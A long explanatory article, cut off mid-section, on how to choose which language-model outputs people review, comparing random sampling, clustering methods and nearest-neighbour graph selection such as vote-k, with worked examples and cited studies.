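# Choosing which AI outputs people should review: clustering, neighbour graphs and the effect of the sample on criteria and labels

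## What has to be decided before anyone reviews an output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. People who build products with LLMs or do research on them want to know whether the replies are good. Open-ended writing, such as a summary or an answer to a patient's question, often has no answer key, so they ask people to read and judge the replies. Because a model produces far more text than anyone can read, someone has to choose which replies the readers see, and that choice affects what the readers conclude.

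An output is one such reply or, for an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps), the record of what it did, which engineers call a trace. The pool is all the outputs that people could review, and the sample is the part of the pool that they do review. The budget is the number of outputs the organisers can have reviewed, or the hours of reviewing available to them. A criterion is a stated standard that reviewers judge by, for instance that a headline must contain no claim missing from the article. A label is a reviewer's verdict on one output, or on which of two outputs is better.

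Researchers now also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade outputs in place of people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences and found that 46% of those from 2025 used an LLM judge, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. A judge may be cheap enough to grade a whole pool, but checking whether it grades well requires human labels, so someone still has to choose which outputs people label.

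### A pool of 1,000 outputs

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 outputs of four kinds. Kind A might be responses to routine requests, and kind D responses to rare requests that the model nearly always gets wrong.

| Kind | Outputs | Share bad | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| B | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| C | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| D | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |

Kind D makes up 2% of the pool but supplies 16 of its 70 bad outputs, or 23%. Nobody knows these numbers when the review begins.

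The budget allows 40 reviews. In simple random sampling a computer draws the 40 so that every output has the same chance of selection. That chance is the output's inclusion probability, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. On average the draw contains 28 outputs of kind A, 8 of B, 3.2 of C and 0.8 of D. The probability that it contains none of kind D is the probability of drawing 40 times running from the other 980:

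980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 941/961 ≈ 0.44

So about 44% of the time, the reviewers see no outputs of kind D, which fails four times in five. About 52% of the time, they see no bad outputs of kind D. A larger pool would hardly change this. If kind D were 2% of 100,000 outputs, a random sample of 40 would miss it about 45% of the time.

A larger sample helps. At 100 reviews the chance of missing kind D falls to about 12%, and getting it under 5% takes roughly 140. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), a guide for engineers, recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces per cycle, with cycles typically lasting two to four weeks. A team that reviewed 100 random outputs from this pool each cycle would still miss kind D in about one cycle out of eight.

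### Representative and diverse samples

One way to include every kind is to take ten outputs from each. That sample will almost certainly expose the problem with kind D, but it will also overstate how common bad outputs are. On average, 11.7 of its 40 outputs will be bad, or 29%, compared with 7% in the whole pool.

A representative sample of 40 contains the kinds of output in about the same proportions as the pool, while a diverse sample of 40 covers many different kinds, whatever their share. Random sampling is representative only on average, and a single draw can easily be lopsided, as the 44% shows.

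Writers on AI often use the word "representative" for both. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguished three senses. A representative sample may reflect the population's distribution, cover its variety, or consist of items that are each typical of some group. Of the 108 papers they examined that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference, 66 described their data in terms of coverage and only 15 in terms of reflecting the population's distribution (a paper could do both). They also warned that averages from a sample built strictly for coverage will differ from those of the population, as happened with the 29%.

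Building a diverse sample is easy when the outputs come with tags. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) started from 26 sample plans of the kind that applicants for US medical research grants must write. A greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the plan that brings in the most new tags, picked 10 plans that together covered all 8 institutes and all 21 keywords in the set. Experts then rated those plans alongside versions written by models. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts, chosen to vary in features such as the speaker's role and the length of the utterance.

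Most pools have no such tags, or have tags unrelated to how the model fails. The usual substitute is an embedding, a list of numbers standing for a text, which another model computes in such a way that similar texts get nearby lists. To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, programmers commonly use cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the similarity depends only on direction. For example, (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 with (6, 8), 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

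Once every output has an embedding, a program can group outputs with similar embeddings into clusters, or build a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each output to the *k* outputs most similar to it. Neither method is guaranteed to recover kinds A to D, because two replies about refunds, one correct and one badly wrong, may have almost the same embedding. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) say that clustering's main limitation is that the result depends on the features and settings someone chose. Random sampling doesn't depend on those choices, but its main limitation in their comparison is that a small batch can miss rare cases, as worked out above.

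### Five purposes of a review

Whether 40 outputs are a good 40 depends on what the labels are for.

People often read outputs to form criteria, because nobody has yet settled what "good" means for the task. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure in which a reviewer reads traces and writes open-ended notes, which help decide what to test for. The sample's variety matters more than its proportions here, because a reviewer is unlikely to write a criterion for a fault that never appeared. The criteria may also keep changing during grading, which researchers call criteria drift.

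When the goal is to compare models, the unit of review is an input together with each model's output for it. An input on which two models do equally well doesn't help decide between them. The informative inputs are those with high model disagreement, where the models' outputs differ most. The choice of inputs can change the result. Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Random*, drew five random samples from each of 16 datasets in which people had already scored the outputs of several systems (137 systems in all). In 14 of the 16 datasets (87.5%), the samples did not all rank the systems in the same order. That figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two systems of nearly equal quality, so the winner may not have changed in all 14.

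A team may instead want to find failures that it does not know about. Reviewing a good output then helps little, so a random sample of 40, with its 28 outputs of kind A, wastes most of the reviews. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, still advise starting with a random sample. If it turns up little, they suggest trying queries written to break the system's rules. They also suggest using existing automatic checks and searching for outliers. Suppose such a search leads to ten outputs of kind D, eight of them bad. The team then knows what to repair, but it does not know that the overall failure rate is 7%.

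Fitting an LLM judge means adjusting its instructions or examples until its verdicts match people's. A judge that passed every output in this pool would agree with careful reviewers 93% of the time while missing every bad output. A random sample of 40 would contain only 2.8 bad outputs on average, so it would reveal few of that judge's mistakes. The sample used for fitting therefore needs enough bad and borderline outputs to show where the judge errs.

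The remaining purpose is to estimate how often something happens across the whole pool. This requires every output to have a known inclusion probability above zero. Simple random sampling meets this requirement, but the probabilities are unknown if a reviewer picks whatever looks interesting. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats human ratings as the quantity to estimate and the judge's ratings as auxiliary measurements. With this approach, even a judge that agrees only modestly with people can reduce the number of human reviews required.

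### How evaluators usually choose

Most studies either choose outputs for review at random or do not say how they chose them. Ruan and colleagues randomly selected 1,404 papers from three language-technology conferences over two years and found 270 in which people had reviewed only a subset of the data. Of these, 60.7% used random sampling and 39.3% did not mention a method. None reported clustering, graph search or any other method. The 39.3% may be slightly too high, because Ruan and colleagues located the methods by searching for the word "sample" and could have missed a paper that described "picking" outputs by hand.

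More recent surveys give better figures on how many outputs people review than on how researchers choose them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long-form generated text. The median sample was 170 outputs, and samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. Fifteen per cent of the papers gave no sample size, and none used a power analysis, the standard way to calculate how many observations a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues answered 37 questions about each paper, but none was about how the researchers selected the outputs.

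Samples in medicine are often smaller. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies, most of which had people evaluate 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a wrong answer may affect a patient's treatment, had the second-lowest median number of outputs of any application. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) covered 71 studies and recorded what the reviewers judged, who they were (usually a panel of five or fewer) and what scales they used, but not how the studies chose the outputs.

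The gap exists even though *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for documenting such experiments, includes a question about how outputs were selected. Its possible answers include a random draw by a script and arbitrary selection by hand, with a note that taking every *n*th output does not count as random.

### Where the advice to use clustering or graph search comes from

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) suggests that evaluators use a smarter method than random sampling to choose outputs for review. The researchers, all at IBM, had built EvaluLLM, a tool in which the user enters a task prompt, selects several models to carry it out, and describes in free text what a good output looks like. An LLM judge then compares the models' outputs in pairs and ranks the models by the share of comparisons they win. The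 user can also pick the best outputs without seeing which model wrote them, and the tool reports how often the judge agreed with the user's choices.

Eight practitioners, mostly data scientists and engineers with recent experience of evaluating models, tried the tool while thinking aloud. Each had to find the best model for writing news headlines. One struggled because he had to define his criteria before he could see any outputs. Another said the small dataset hid a problem, and asked whether it would make sense, with 1,000 items, to run the whole batch and only then discover that the criteria needed changing.

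Pan and colleagues concluded from such comments that users should refine their criteria on a subset before scaling up. They recommended choosing "diverse and representative outputs" and named clustering and graph-based search as techniques that could help. The interviews are reasonable evidence for starting with a subset, but not for how to choose one, because the test dataset had 10 examples and nobody had to select any. Pan and colleagues list the eight participants, the single tool and the single dataset as limitations. Their recommendation also doesn't address the conflict between diversity and representativeness. With 40 reviews for the example pool, kind D gets one place in a proportional sample and ten in an evenly spread one.

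For the techniques themselves they cite two earlier papers, neither of which is about evaluation. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Instance Selection for Few-Shot Neural Text Generation*, used clustering to decide which examples people should annotate for training a text generator. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, used a nearest-neighbour graph to decide which examples people should annotate for use in a model's prompt. Both groups judged a selection by how well a model performed after learning from it. In a review, people learn from the selection, and it succeeds if they write better criteria, find more faults or arrive at a more accurate figure. The two goals can conflict, because an odd output may mislead a model that trains on a few dozen examples and yet be the one a reviewer most needs to read.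 Showing whether clustering or graph search helps reviewers therefore requires separate evidence.

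## Grouping similar outputs and picking from each group

Pan and colleagues recommended clustering but did not set out a procedure. A team has to choose which text to embed, compute the embeddings, group them into clusters, decide how many outputs to review from each cluster, and pick those outputs. Even if each choice is reasonable, the sample can miss every failure.

### What to embed

The obvious things to embed are the inputs and the outputs. Embedding the inputs groups outputs by what users asked for, and a team can do it before any model has replied. Embedding the outputs also captures differences between the replies, such as a refusal or a switch of language.

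Another option is to have an LLM answer the same question about each output, then embed the answers and cluster them. *Clio* (2024) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that does this with users' conversations. For instance, an LLM describes the task the user wanted done, and the system clusters those descriptions. The clusters depend on the question, so asking what went wrong would group the outputs by fault, provided the LLM detects the faults.

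Text that every output shares makes clustering harder. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), which clustered LLM-written descriptions of 363 US cities, points out that a repeated opening clause adds the same vector to every average of word embeddings. This shrinks the relative distances between texts, so it makes sense to strip stock greetings and disclaimers before clustering. Another problem is that when a pool mixes several models, the wordiest may supply most of the text. *EconEvals* (2025) clustered paragraphs from models' notes, then repeated the analysis with the same number of paragraphs from each model, and got similar results.

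Programmers often scale each embedding to length 1 before clustering. The squared distance between two such embeddings is 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*), so the closest pairs also have the highest cosine similarity.

### What each algorithm looks for

The best-known algorithm, k-means, divides the pool into *k* clusters, where someone sets *k* in advance. It tries to minimise

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*(*i*)‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of output *i* and *μ*(*i*) is the centre of its cluster, meaning the average of the embeddings in it. The program starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns each output to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average of its outputs, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting centres can give different clusters, so programmers usually run it several times and keep the lowest total.

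A k-means centre is an average, and there may be no output at that exact spot. In k-medoids the centres have to be actual outputs. It chooses a set *S* of *k* outputs to minimise the total distance from every output to its nearest pick:

Σᵢ min over *s* in *S* of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *s*)

Facility location is a closely related method that uses similarities instead of distances. It looks for the picks that maximise the sum of each output's similarity to its nearest pick. If similarity equals a constant minus distance, both methods have the same best set of picks. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the output that raises the sum most. If no similarity is negative, it always reaches at least 63% of the best possible sum.

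Both objectives tolerate one badly covered output if the rest are close to a pick. The k-center objective does not, because it minimises the single worst distance:

maxᵢ min over *s* in *S* of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *s*)

Farthest-first picking is a quick, approximate way to keep every output close to one that was picked. It starts from any output and keeps adding the one farthest from everything picked so far. The largest distance from any output to its nearest pick is never more than twice the smallest possible for the same number of picks.

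Suppose ten outputs lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25, and there is time to read two.

| Method | Picks | Total distance to nearest pick | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, output nearest each centre | 2 and 13 | 24 | 12 |
| k-medoids | 2 and 12 | 23 | 13 |
| k-center, exact | 4 and 25 | 40 | 9 |
| Farthest-first, starting at 2 | 2 and 25 | 44 | 11 |

With k-medoids, and so with facility location, the reviewer reads a typical member of each group and never sees the odd output at 25. With k-center, the odd output is one of the two picks, which is useful if it is a strange failure but wasteful if it is a blank page. K-means falls between the two because squaring the distances gives distant outputs extra influence, so the output at 25 pulls the second centre to 14.2. If that output were at 30 instead, k-means would put it in its own cluster, while k-medoids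 would still pick 2 and 12.

Ward's method builds clusters from the bottom up. Every output starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the k-means total. For clusters *a* and *b*, with *n*ₐ and *n*_b members, the addition is

*n*ₐ*n*_b / (*n*ₐ + *n*_b) × ‖*μ*ₐ − *μ*_b‖²

The merges form a tree, so a team can look at 5 clusters or 50 without running the clustering again. In the example, the output at 25 forms its own cluster when there are three clusters and joins the group from 10 to 13 when there are two.

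HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, finds crowded regions separated by emptier space. The user sets a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters. The algorithm first stretches the distances around outputs in sparse regions, then links the nearest outputs into a tree. It discards branches smaller than the minimum size and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. It leaves the remaining outputs unassigned and labels them "noise". With a minimum size of three, the example gives two clusters, 0 to 4 and 10 to 13, and leaves 25 unassigned. Sampling only from the clusters excludes the oddest outputs in the pool, so the unassigned outputs need a share of the review budget too.

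### Dividing 40 reviews among the clusters

This example returns to the pool of 1,000 outputs and assumes for now that the clusters match kinds A to D exactly. Proportional allocation divides the 40 reviews by cluster size, giving the clusters 28, 8, 3 and 1 after rounding. Equal allocation gives each cluster ten. If the team picks at random within clusters, the chance of seeing at least one bad output of each kind is as follows.

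| Kind | Proportional: outputs read | Chance of a bad one | Equal: outputs read | Chance of a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 44% | 10 | 18% |
| B | 8 | 58% | 10 | 66% |
| C | 3 | 58% | 10 | 95% |
| D | 1 | 80% | 10 | 100% |

Under proportional allocation, reviewers read mostly routine replies and see about three bad outputs in total. Rounding guarantees that they see one bad output of kind D, whereas simple random sampling shows one only 48% of the time. But if the cluster had contained 12 outputs instead of 20, its share would have rounded down to zero.

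Under equal allocation, about eight of the bad outputs reviewers see come from kind D, so they will understand that failure well. They will probably see nothing wrong with kind A, even though it has nearly as many of the pool's bad outputs as kind D.

A compromise is to guarantee each cluster a minimum and share out the rest by size. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, used a minimum of three, which here would give 23, 9, 5 and 3 reviews. Saban grouped benchmark questions mainly by which of 18 models failed them, then aimed to rank the clusters by how badly a given model did on each. In a best-case test, with clusters built partly from that model's own results, this rule recovered the ranking almost perfectly (rank correlation about 0.95) from 10 or 25 questions. Equal allocation scored zero, because it spread 25 questions over 25 clusters and Saban considered three per cluster necessary to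 estimate a failure rate. The two methods tied at 50 questions, and equal allocation was slightly ahead from 100 upwards. When reviews are few, concentrating them in a few clusters may therefore be better for measuring failure rates, though reviewing one output from each cluster may still be more useful for discovering what can go wrong.

The alternative is to set *k* equal to the budget and read one output per cluster. Common kinds of output still get more of the reviews, because k-means tends to place more centres where there are more outputs.

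### The typical member or a random one

Many programs show the output nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives a clear but possibly false idea of what the cluster is about. Toponymy's *Exemplar Text Selection*, a tutorial for a software library that names clusters, compares selection methods on 35,227 titles of machine-learning papers. In one large cluster, the eight most central titles suggested that the topic was statistical methods, but a random draw of 32 titles showed that it was classical machine learning in general. Facility location did better than the central picks because it took titles from several of the cluster's outlying branches. The tutorial describes facility location as minimising the maximum distance, which is the k-center objective. The comparison was informal and covered only a few clusters, but a reviewer who reads only central outputs runs the same risk of misjudging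 a cluster.

Picking at random within each cluster also gives each output a known inclusion probability. With ten reviews per cluster, that probability is 1.4% for an output of kind A and 50% for one of kind D. A statistician can later use these figures to correct the failure rate.

### The first test, and a later one with human ratings

In their study of training examples, Chang and colleagues used k-means to split each unlabelled dataset into as many clusters as they could afford annotations, and took the input nearest each centre. They then trained BART, a language model from 2019, on 10, 50 or 100 annotated examples. The tasks were describing restaurants from structured data, summarising news articles and writing questions about a passage. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a human-written text, and averaged ten trials per method. With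 100 examples the scores were:

| Task | Random | k-means, main result | k-means, fine-tuned BART embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 26.22 | 27.13 | 26.46 |
| News summaries | 35.24 | 36.31 | 36.31 |
| Questions | 7.65 | 9.33 | 9.55 |

The last two columns should be identical, since Chang and colleagues say they computed their embeddings with fine-tuned BART. But for restaurants and questions, the main results match the scores they list elsewhere for FastText, an older embedding method. With fine-tuned BART, the gain on restaurants falls from 0.91 to 0.24 points.

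They also tried other embeddings. Across four embedding models, two ways of combining word vectors and three tasks, k-means scored below random sampling in 12 of 24 cases, so whether clustering helped depended heavily on the embedding.

There is better evidence that clustering gives steadier results. With ten restaurant examples, the reported spread between trials was 7.12 for random sampling and 2.33 for k-means. But Chang and colleagues also noted that the best random samples beat k-means by a wide margin, so k-means did not find the best selection. On the question task, they compared ways of picking inputs from each cluster. Those nearest the centres did slightly better than random members, and those farthest away did worst. This may not hold when people are learning from the examples.

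*The SelectGen Challenge* (2021) proposed a shared competition to find better selection methods for training. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) ran a test closer to human review in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* They used machine translations in nine language pairs that people had already rated, and tested how well a subset reproduced the full set's comparison between systems. For each pair of systems, their measure compares the confidence that one is better, as calculated from the subset and from the full set. Averaged over subsets of 5% to 50%, random sampling scored 91.6%. Making as many clusters as there were items to select, and taking the item nearest each centre, scored 92.3% when they clustered the source texts and 91.8% when they clustered the translations. Weighting each selected item by the size of its cluster lowered these scores to 91.5%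 and 89.3%.

So clustering was slightly better than random sampling at comparing systems, and methods that looked for differences between the systems' outputs did better still. Weighting assumes that people would rate the other members of a cluster much like the one they read. Given the drop after weighting, this was evidently not true of the translations.

### When the clusters follow topic and not quality

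That assumption often fails because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested whether embedding-based methods could tell faithful answers from hallucinations, which are claims that the source documents do not support. The methods wrongly flagged none of the faithful answers when the hallucinations were artificial, but 100%, 88% and 50% of them on three benchmarks of real hallucinations. Clusters built from such embeddings would put right and wrong answers together.

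Results differ when a fault changes the content of the whole reply. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plotted 1,024 replies from one model to each of three prompts that invited unsafe answers. Safe and unsafe replies mostly occupied separate regions. A refusal shares little wording with a set of dangerous instructions.

Saban measured how much topic affects clustering. When the clusters were based only on the text of the benchmark questions, 60% of them contained questions from only one benchmark, and HDBSCAN left 45% of the questions unassigned. When the embedding consisted mainly of each question's pass/fail results across models, only 13% of the clusters stayed within one benchmark, and 3% of the questions were unassigned. A team with an unreviewed pool cannot use this second method because it does not yet know which outputs pass or fail.

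Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, tested clustering after an LLM had described what was wrong with each output. They used 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, which people had already sorted by type of fault. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each fault. The researchers then clustered the descriptions and measured agreement with the human groups on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical groups. Using embeddings from BERT, a model from 2018, k-means scored 0.05 and HDBSCAN 0.01. Having an LLM do the grouping raised agreement only to between 0.07 and 0.17.

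The fault descriptions were also a source of error, since GPT-4o identified the same fault as the human annotator in just 66% of cases. With artificial descriptions rephrased from a fixed list of faults, k-means reached 0.44. Newer embeddings might do better than BERT, and people can reasonably group faults in different ways. Still, these results don't justify treating a cluster of LLM-written fault descriptions as a type of fault until someone has read some of the outputs.

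LLMs can also fail when asked to group a long list in one prompt. In the same study, GPT-4o grouped 100 artificial descriptions perfectly, but its agreement score fell to 0.05 when it was given 1,000. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* reports a similar problem with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. When asked to sort all 363 city descriptions at once, it left out part of the list and added places that were not on it. Chirkova and colleagues got steadier results by showing the LLM one description at a time and asking whether it belonged to an existing group or needed a new one.

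Some methods give an LLM a smaller role. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) replaces the numerical centres of k-means with written summaries, which people can read. But the clusters still depend on how the texts were first embedded, as *LEDGER* (2026) notes of several such methods.

### Unstable clusters and absorbed failures

The choice of embedding can even change the number of clusters. *LLMs Enable Bag-of-Texts Representations for Short-Text Clustering* (2025) ran HDBSCAN on bank customers' queries that people had sorted into 77 categories. This produced 2 clusters with plain BERT embeddings and 73 with refined ones. The clustering settings also matter. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots, found that one tool's default settings left too many texts unassigned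 or made the clusters too broad. The researchers adjusted them until fewer than 15% of texts were unassigned and there were 60 to 100 clusters. Those targets are sensible for a readable overview of a corpus, but meeting them doesn't show that any cluster corresponds to a fault.

Repeating the clustering with other values of *k*, other starting points and another embedding model will expose groups that exist only under one setting. Stability alone is weak reassurance, however. *JE-IRT* (2025) clustered exam questions with *k* from 37 to 87 and ten random starts, and its measures barely changed from one start to another. Yet the silhouette scores were low throughout. For each item, this score is

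(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 indicates well-separated clusters, and one near 0 indicates that the algorithm has drawn borders through a continuous spread of texts.

The clustering error that most damages a review is putting a rare failure in a large cluster. Suppose the algorithm puts the 20 outputs of kind D in with the 700 of kind A and splits kind B in two, so that there are still four clusters. Equal allocation now takes ten outputs from a cluster of 720, and the chance of missing kind D is 75%, against 44% for simple random sampling. Equal allocation was the best method for exposing kind D, but with this error it is much worse than not clustering. Picking the outputs nearest the centre would make a miss even more likely.

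Automatic checks can easily miss failures absorbed into a large cluster. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) has an LLM summarise the five texts nearest each centre and judge whether they share a theme. That will catch a cluster with a muddled core, but it will pass the cluster of 720, whose core consists of routine replies. A better check is to read a few random members of each large cluster and a few from its edge. Once labels exist, the team can also compare the share of bad outputs across clusters. If it is about the same everywhere, the clusters are of little use for predicting quality, and a random sample would probably have worked as well.

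### Clustering sentences so that people can read more outputs

Clustering can also make it quicker to read many outputs, so that there is less need to choose among them. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, designed a tool for comparing tens to hundreds of responses to the same or similar prompts. Its main algorithm, Positional Diction Clustering, groups sentences from different responses that use similar words in similar places. For sentences *X* and *Y*, the similarity in wording is

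(words of *X* that appear in *Y* + words of *Y* that appear in *X*) / (words in *X* + words in *Y*)

"Read the introduction first" and "Start with the introduction" share two words, so they score (2 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The program multiplies this by 1.5 and adds a score for how close the sentences' relative positions are. Starting with the pairs most alike in wording, it merges two sentences' groups if the sum exceeds 1.2 and at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group come from different responses. Sentences with no counterpart stay on their own.

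One view shows whole responses in a grid, with matching sentences in the same colour. The other lists matching sentences under one another and greys out repeated words. Both views keep the full text, so a reader can see what the algorithm failed to group.

Gero and colleagues compared the tool with a plain list of responses in a test with 24 graduate students. When the students had to choose one of nine draft emails, the tool made no significant difference. When they had to describe how 25 responses from GPT-3.5 differed from 25 from GPT-4, they found significantly more differences with the tool. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes on average against 8.8, which may explain part of the gain. The tool also had simpler features, such as highlighting unusual words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the clustering. However, students used the coloured grid most and liked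 it best. Several said they skipped sentences in a colour they had already read, and one looked for uncoloured text because it was probably unique.

In eight case studies, people brought their own tasks and viewed up to 100 responses at once. A journalist who had been testing her prompts a few responses at a time found that they failed once in 50 responses, often enough to break the web application she was planning. The method worked less well on stories and poems, which varied so much that nothing matched, and on sets of responses with so many matches that the colours stopped being useful. A participant comparing legal arguments found that sentences listed apart from their responses lacked the context she needed to judge them.

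## Choosing outputs from a graph of nearest neighbours

Pan and colleagues also suggested graph-based search. A nearest-neighbour graph links similar outputs, and an algorithm uses those links to decide which ones people read. Because the graph doesn't sort outputs into groups, a rare failure can't be lost in a large cluster.

### Building the graph

A program computes an embedding for each output, compares every pair, and draws a link from each output to the *k* others with the highest cosine similarity. Here *k* is the number of links per output, not the number of clusters as in k-means. A pool of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in seconds. For pools of millions, programmers use approximate search.

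The ten outputs from the last section, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25 along a line, show how this works on uneven data. With *k* = 2, the output at 0 links to those at 1 and 2, and the output at 12 links to those at 11 and 13. No link crosses the gap between 4 and 10, so the graph splits into two pieces, even though the number of pieces wasn't set in advance. The output at 25 links to its nearest neighbours, at 12 and 13, even though they are far away, but no output links back to it.

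Giving every output the same number of links works better than linking all outputs within a fixed distance, because the links can be short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones. A fixed distance of 2 would leave the output at 25 with no links. A distance of 12 would link it to the output at 13, but would also link the output at 0 to those at 10, 11 and 12.

Someone still has to choose *k*, and the links depend on the embeddings just as clusters do.

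### Vote-k

Su and colleagues designed vote-k to choose which examples people should label for a model's prompt. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without further training.

Each link to an output counts as a vote for it. The score of a candidate *u* is

score(*u*) = Σ *s*(*v*), summed over the unselected outputs *v* that link to *u*

where *s*(*v*) is the value of the vote from *v*:

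*s*(*v*) = *ρ*^(−*n*(*v*))

Here *n*(*v*) is the number of *v*'s *k* neighbours already in the sample, and *ρ* is a discount factor greater than 1. With *ρ* = 10, *v*'s vote counts as 1 if none of its neighbours is in the sample, 0.1 if one is, and 0.01 if two are. The program picks the candidate with the highest score, moves it into the sample, recalculates the scores and repeats. Counting votes favours outputs that resemble many others, and the discount steers later picks towards parts of the pool the sample does not yet cover.

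This loop fills only a tenth of the budget. Suppose the budget is 100. After the first ten picks, people label them, and the program puts them in a language model's prompt as worked examples. The model then answers all the remaining inputs. Its confidence in each answer is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words):

confidence = (1/*q*) Σ log *p*(token *t*), for an answer of *q* tokens

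The program sorts the remaining inputs by confidence and discards the most confident tenth. It fills the other 90 places with high-scoring candidates spread evenly over the rest of the confidence range. The paper's main text and pseudocode describe this step differently. The main text uses 100 equal buckets and takes one candidate from each of the 90 least confident. The pseudocode uses ten buckets and takes several candidates from each of nine.

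The second stage is poorly suited to reviewing existing outputs. A team could measure confidence using the log-probabilities from the model that wrote the outputs, or an LLM judge's confidence in its verdicts. But discarding the most confident tenth would hide the most confident errors, which reviewers may most need to see.

Fast vote-k drops the second stage and selects all the examples by votes. Su and colleagues report that it runs more than ten times faster and performs almost as well. It needs only the embeddings, so it is better suited to choosing outputs to review.

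### A case with eight outputs

Suppose a pool has eight outputs, *a* to *h*, with *k* = 1 and *ρ* = 10. The nearest neighbour of *b*, *c*, *d* and *h* is *a*, and the nearest neighbour of *a* is *b*. The nearest neighbour of *f* and *g* is *e*, and the nearest neighbour of *e* is *f*.

In the first round, *a* has four votes, *e* has two, and *b* and *f* have one each. Fast vote-k picks *a*, so *a*'s vote for *b* no longer counts. In the second round, it picks *e*, which has two votes to *f*'s one. The sample now has one output from each group. It does not include *h*, which has no votes.

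The discount makes no difference here, because the outputs that voted for *a* have no second vote to discount. It does make a difference when *k* = 2. Suppose *c*, *d* and *h* have *b* as their second neighbour, *a* and *b* have *c* as theirs, and *e*, *f* and *g* all link to one another. If ties go to the earlier letter, the scores are as follows.

| Output | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
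| *a* | **4** | in sample | in sample |
| *b* | 4 | 0.3 | **0.3** |
| *c* | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *e* | 2 | **2** | in sample |
| *f* | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| *g* | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discount cuts *b*'s three votes to 0.3, so *e* wins the second round. Without it, *b* would have won by three votes to two, and the first two picks would have come from the same group. The third pick comes from the first group again. Because *d* and *h* have no votes, they will enter the sample only when no remaining output has any.

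So vote-k covers groups and skips isolated outputs. On the ten outputs along the line, with *k* = 2, it picks 2 and 12, the same pair as k-medoids, and leaves out 25. If *h* is a bizarre reply that resembles *a* slightly more than it resembles any other output, a team looking for unknown failures should read it. To catch such replies, the team could set aside a few reviews for the outputs with the fewest incoming links.

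### How many links to draw

Su and colleagues used *k* = 150 with pools of 3,000 texts. In the example pool of 1,000, the same *k* would work badly for kind D, the rare kind with 20 outputs that the model nearly always gets wrong. Each output of kind D has only 19 others of its kind to link to, so at least 131 of its links must lead to outputs of other kinds. As soon as one of those outputs enters the sample, the kind D output's vote falls to a tenth of its value. In effect, the algorithm treats kind D as covered by an output of another kind.

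With *k* = 10, all of kind D's links can stay within the kind, provided the embeddings separate it from the rest. Votes for its members then keep their full value until one of them enters the sample. But each output receives ten links on average, and 40 picks would need about 24 links each to cover the pool. The sample may still include no outputs of kind D if enough outputs elsewhere have more votes. A team can run the selection with several values of *k* and see which outputs appear each time.

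### IDEAL

*IDEAL* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same kind of graph but scores a whole sample by how far activity would spread from it. The idea comes from research on social networks, where the aim is to find the people who would spread news to the most others.

Each link from *v* to *u* gets a weight:

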